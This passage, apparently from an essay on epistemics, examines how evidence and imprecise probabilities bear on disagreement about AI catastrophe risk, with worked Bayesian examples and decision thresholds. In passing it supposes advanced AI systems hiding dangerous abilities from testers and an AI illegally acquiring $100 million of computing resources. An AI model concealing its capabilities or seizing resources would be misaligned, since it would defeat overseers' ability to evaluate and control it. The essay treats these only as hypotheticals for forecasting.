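|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of catastrophe each year | 2.9:1 | 194:1 |
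| 1% chance each year | 1.1:1 | 1.7:1 |
| No danger until someone builds a superintelligence | 1:1 | 1:1 |

According to the essay, people could observe a thousand years of safe AI without the evidence outweighing their priors. But those years would be evidence of about 23,000:1 against the theory that AI carries a 1% risk every year. The claim does hold for the last theory in the table as long as no one builds a superintelligence, and many pessimists believe something like that theory.

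Even those pessimists can make predictions that optimists would not. Suppose the pessimistic theory gives an 80% chance that testers will catch advanced systems hiding dangerous abilities, and the optimistic theory gives 20%. Someone who thinks the theories are equally likely, and that catastrophe is 90% likely under the pessimistic theory and 1% likely under the optimistic one, starts with a 45.5% probability of catastrophe. If testers do catch such systems, the odds become 4:1 in favor of the pessimistic theory, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 72%. Several independent results of this kind could overcome a large difference in priors.

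The opposite reactions to one event may not last either. The optimist expected the security flaws to make governments act. Suppose the optimist put the chance of strict new rules within two years at 70% and the pessimist put it at 20%. Getting the rules would favour the optimist's view by 3.5:1, and not getting them would favour the pessimist's by about 2.7:1. Whether a gap grows or shrinks over many events depends on how often they push people apart, and the essay says only that a substantial fraction do.

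A commenter objected more broadly that people can predict extinction without a precedent. If a moon-sized meteor were approaching a planet that had never been hit, its inhabitants could use physics to predict their extinction. The commenter thought that the world likewise contains plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, and that a perfect reasoner could use it to settle the question of AI risk. Such a reasoner could even simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence.

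The essay's author answered that people agree about how meteors work but not about how AI would cause a disaster or be made safe. Unlimited computing power would not help a reasoner who didn't know which rules to simulate. The author accepted that frameworks may differ in how well they predict some present-day events, but said that good models are modular, so a pessimist whose short-term predictions fail can adopt the optimist's short-term model and keep their own view of what happens later.

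That reply works when the two parts are separate. Someone who expects danger because training gives systems unintended goals has a reason to predict such goals in today's systems, so failing to find them should count somewhat against the theory. If the pessimist then says the goals will appear only in more capable systems, they have changed the theory to fit the evidence, unless they said this from the start, in which case the failure doesn't count against it. The essay therefore identifies a real limit on some theories of AI risk, but it doesn't prove that evidence can never bring people's views closer together.

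The author's own proposal is that rivals agree in advance on an event that must come before a catastrophe, and on how it would change their estimates. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. If both sides agreed that catastrophe requires this event and gave it a 5% chance, neither could put the chance of catastrophe above 5%. But useful events are hard to find. The best question in the Forecasting Research Institute's project was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' estimates.

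### Deciding with a set of probabilities

People have to make decisions whether or not they agree on a number. Suppose a $10 billion precaution would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The precaution is worth its price if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A government that wants to minimise expected losses and rejects the precaution is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it refuses to give a number.

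Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, so nobody needs an estimate to justify them. But some precautions are worthwhile only if the risk is real, and ruling them all out amounts to treating the risk as negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object to using a disputed number to limit people's freedom, though that objection has less force against spending money on research.

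Knowing the threshold can also make a precise estimate unnecessary. According to the February 2026 essay, Bostrom works out the best choice for probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% in his paper on when to build superintelligence, rather than defending a particular probability.

Supporters of imprecise probabilities represent a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each assign an exact probability. If the members' estimates run from 1% to 5%, they all approve the $10 billion precaution, but if the estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, some members reject it.

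A person could break the tie by choosing the option with the best worst case, which here means buying the precaution, or by taking an average. Both methods reintroduce a weighting, because each gives some members' opinions more influence than others. A person who refuses to break the tie still either buys the precaution or doesn't.

The philosopher Adam Elga objected that sets of probabilities can allow foolish choices. In his example, someone offers you two bets on the same claim, one after the other. The first costs you $10 if the claim is true and pays $15 if it is false. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability would want at least one bet, because refusing the first makes sense only if that probability is above 60%, and refusing the second only if it is below 40%. A person whose committee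 ranges from 10% to 80% could seemingly refuse both.

*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* tries to answer Elga. The committee can avoid the foolish choice by judging the two decisions together. Every member thinks refusing both bets is worse than taking at least one, so the committee rules out refusing both, even though its members disagree about each bet separately.

Each committee member can also update by Bayes' rule, though this can widen the range, as it did for Harms's two imaginary people. A person who tries to express total ignorance by including every probability between 0% and 100% can't learn from evidence short of proof, because the range will still be 0% to 100% after they update. To learn, they have to exclude some values first, and people will disagree about which ones.

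A range is particularly useful for reporting uncertainty about how much arguments overlap. In the earlier example of two arguments rated 4:1, a reader who can't tell whether the second restates the first or is independent of it could report 31–64% and explain that the range reflects this uncertainty.

Belief and Plausibility look like the ends of such a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that sets of probabilities can represent belief functions to some extent. But Lohn warns against always reading Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range after combining conflicting evidence. In the example of the two reports, both put the lowest value at 10%, but Dempster's rule produced a Belief of 8%.

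### Verdicts in words

Some assessments use no numbers at all. Anthropic, for example, changed its verdict from "very low" risk in July 2026 to "low" in September 2026, which shows that its estimate rose but not by how much. A reader who reads the phrases as 0.1% and 1% would infer evidence of about 10:1, while one who reads them as 2% and 3% would infer only 1.5:1. The words also don't show whether the precaution in the earlier example, with its threshold of 0.2%, was already justified in July.

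People interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% probability of doom as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call a probability optimistic only if it were about a thousand times smaller. They think experts turn vague fears into precise numbers and policymakers turn those numbers back into vague fears, so both might as well use plain words. But Khan's number let other people see that they disagreed with her about what counts as optimism. If she had said only that the risk was low, many might have agreed with her while having a very different probability in mind.
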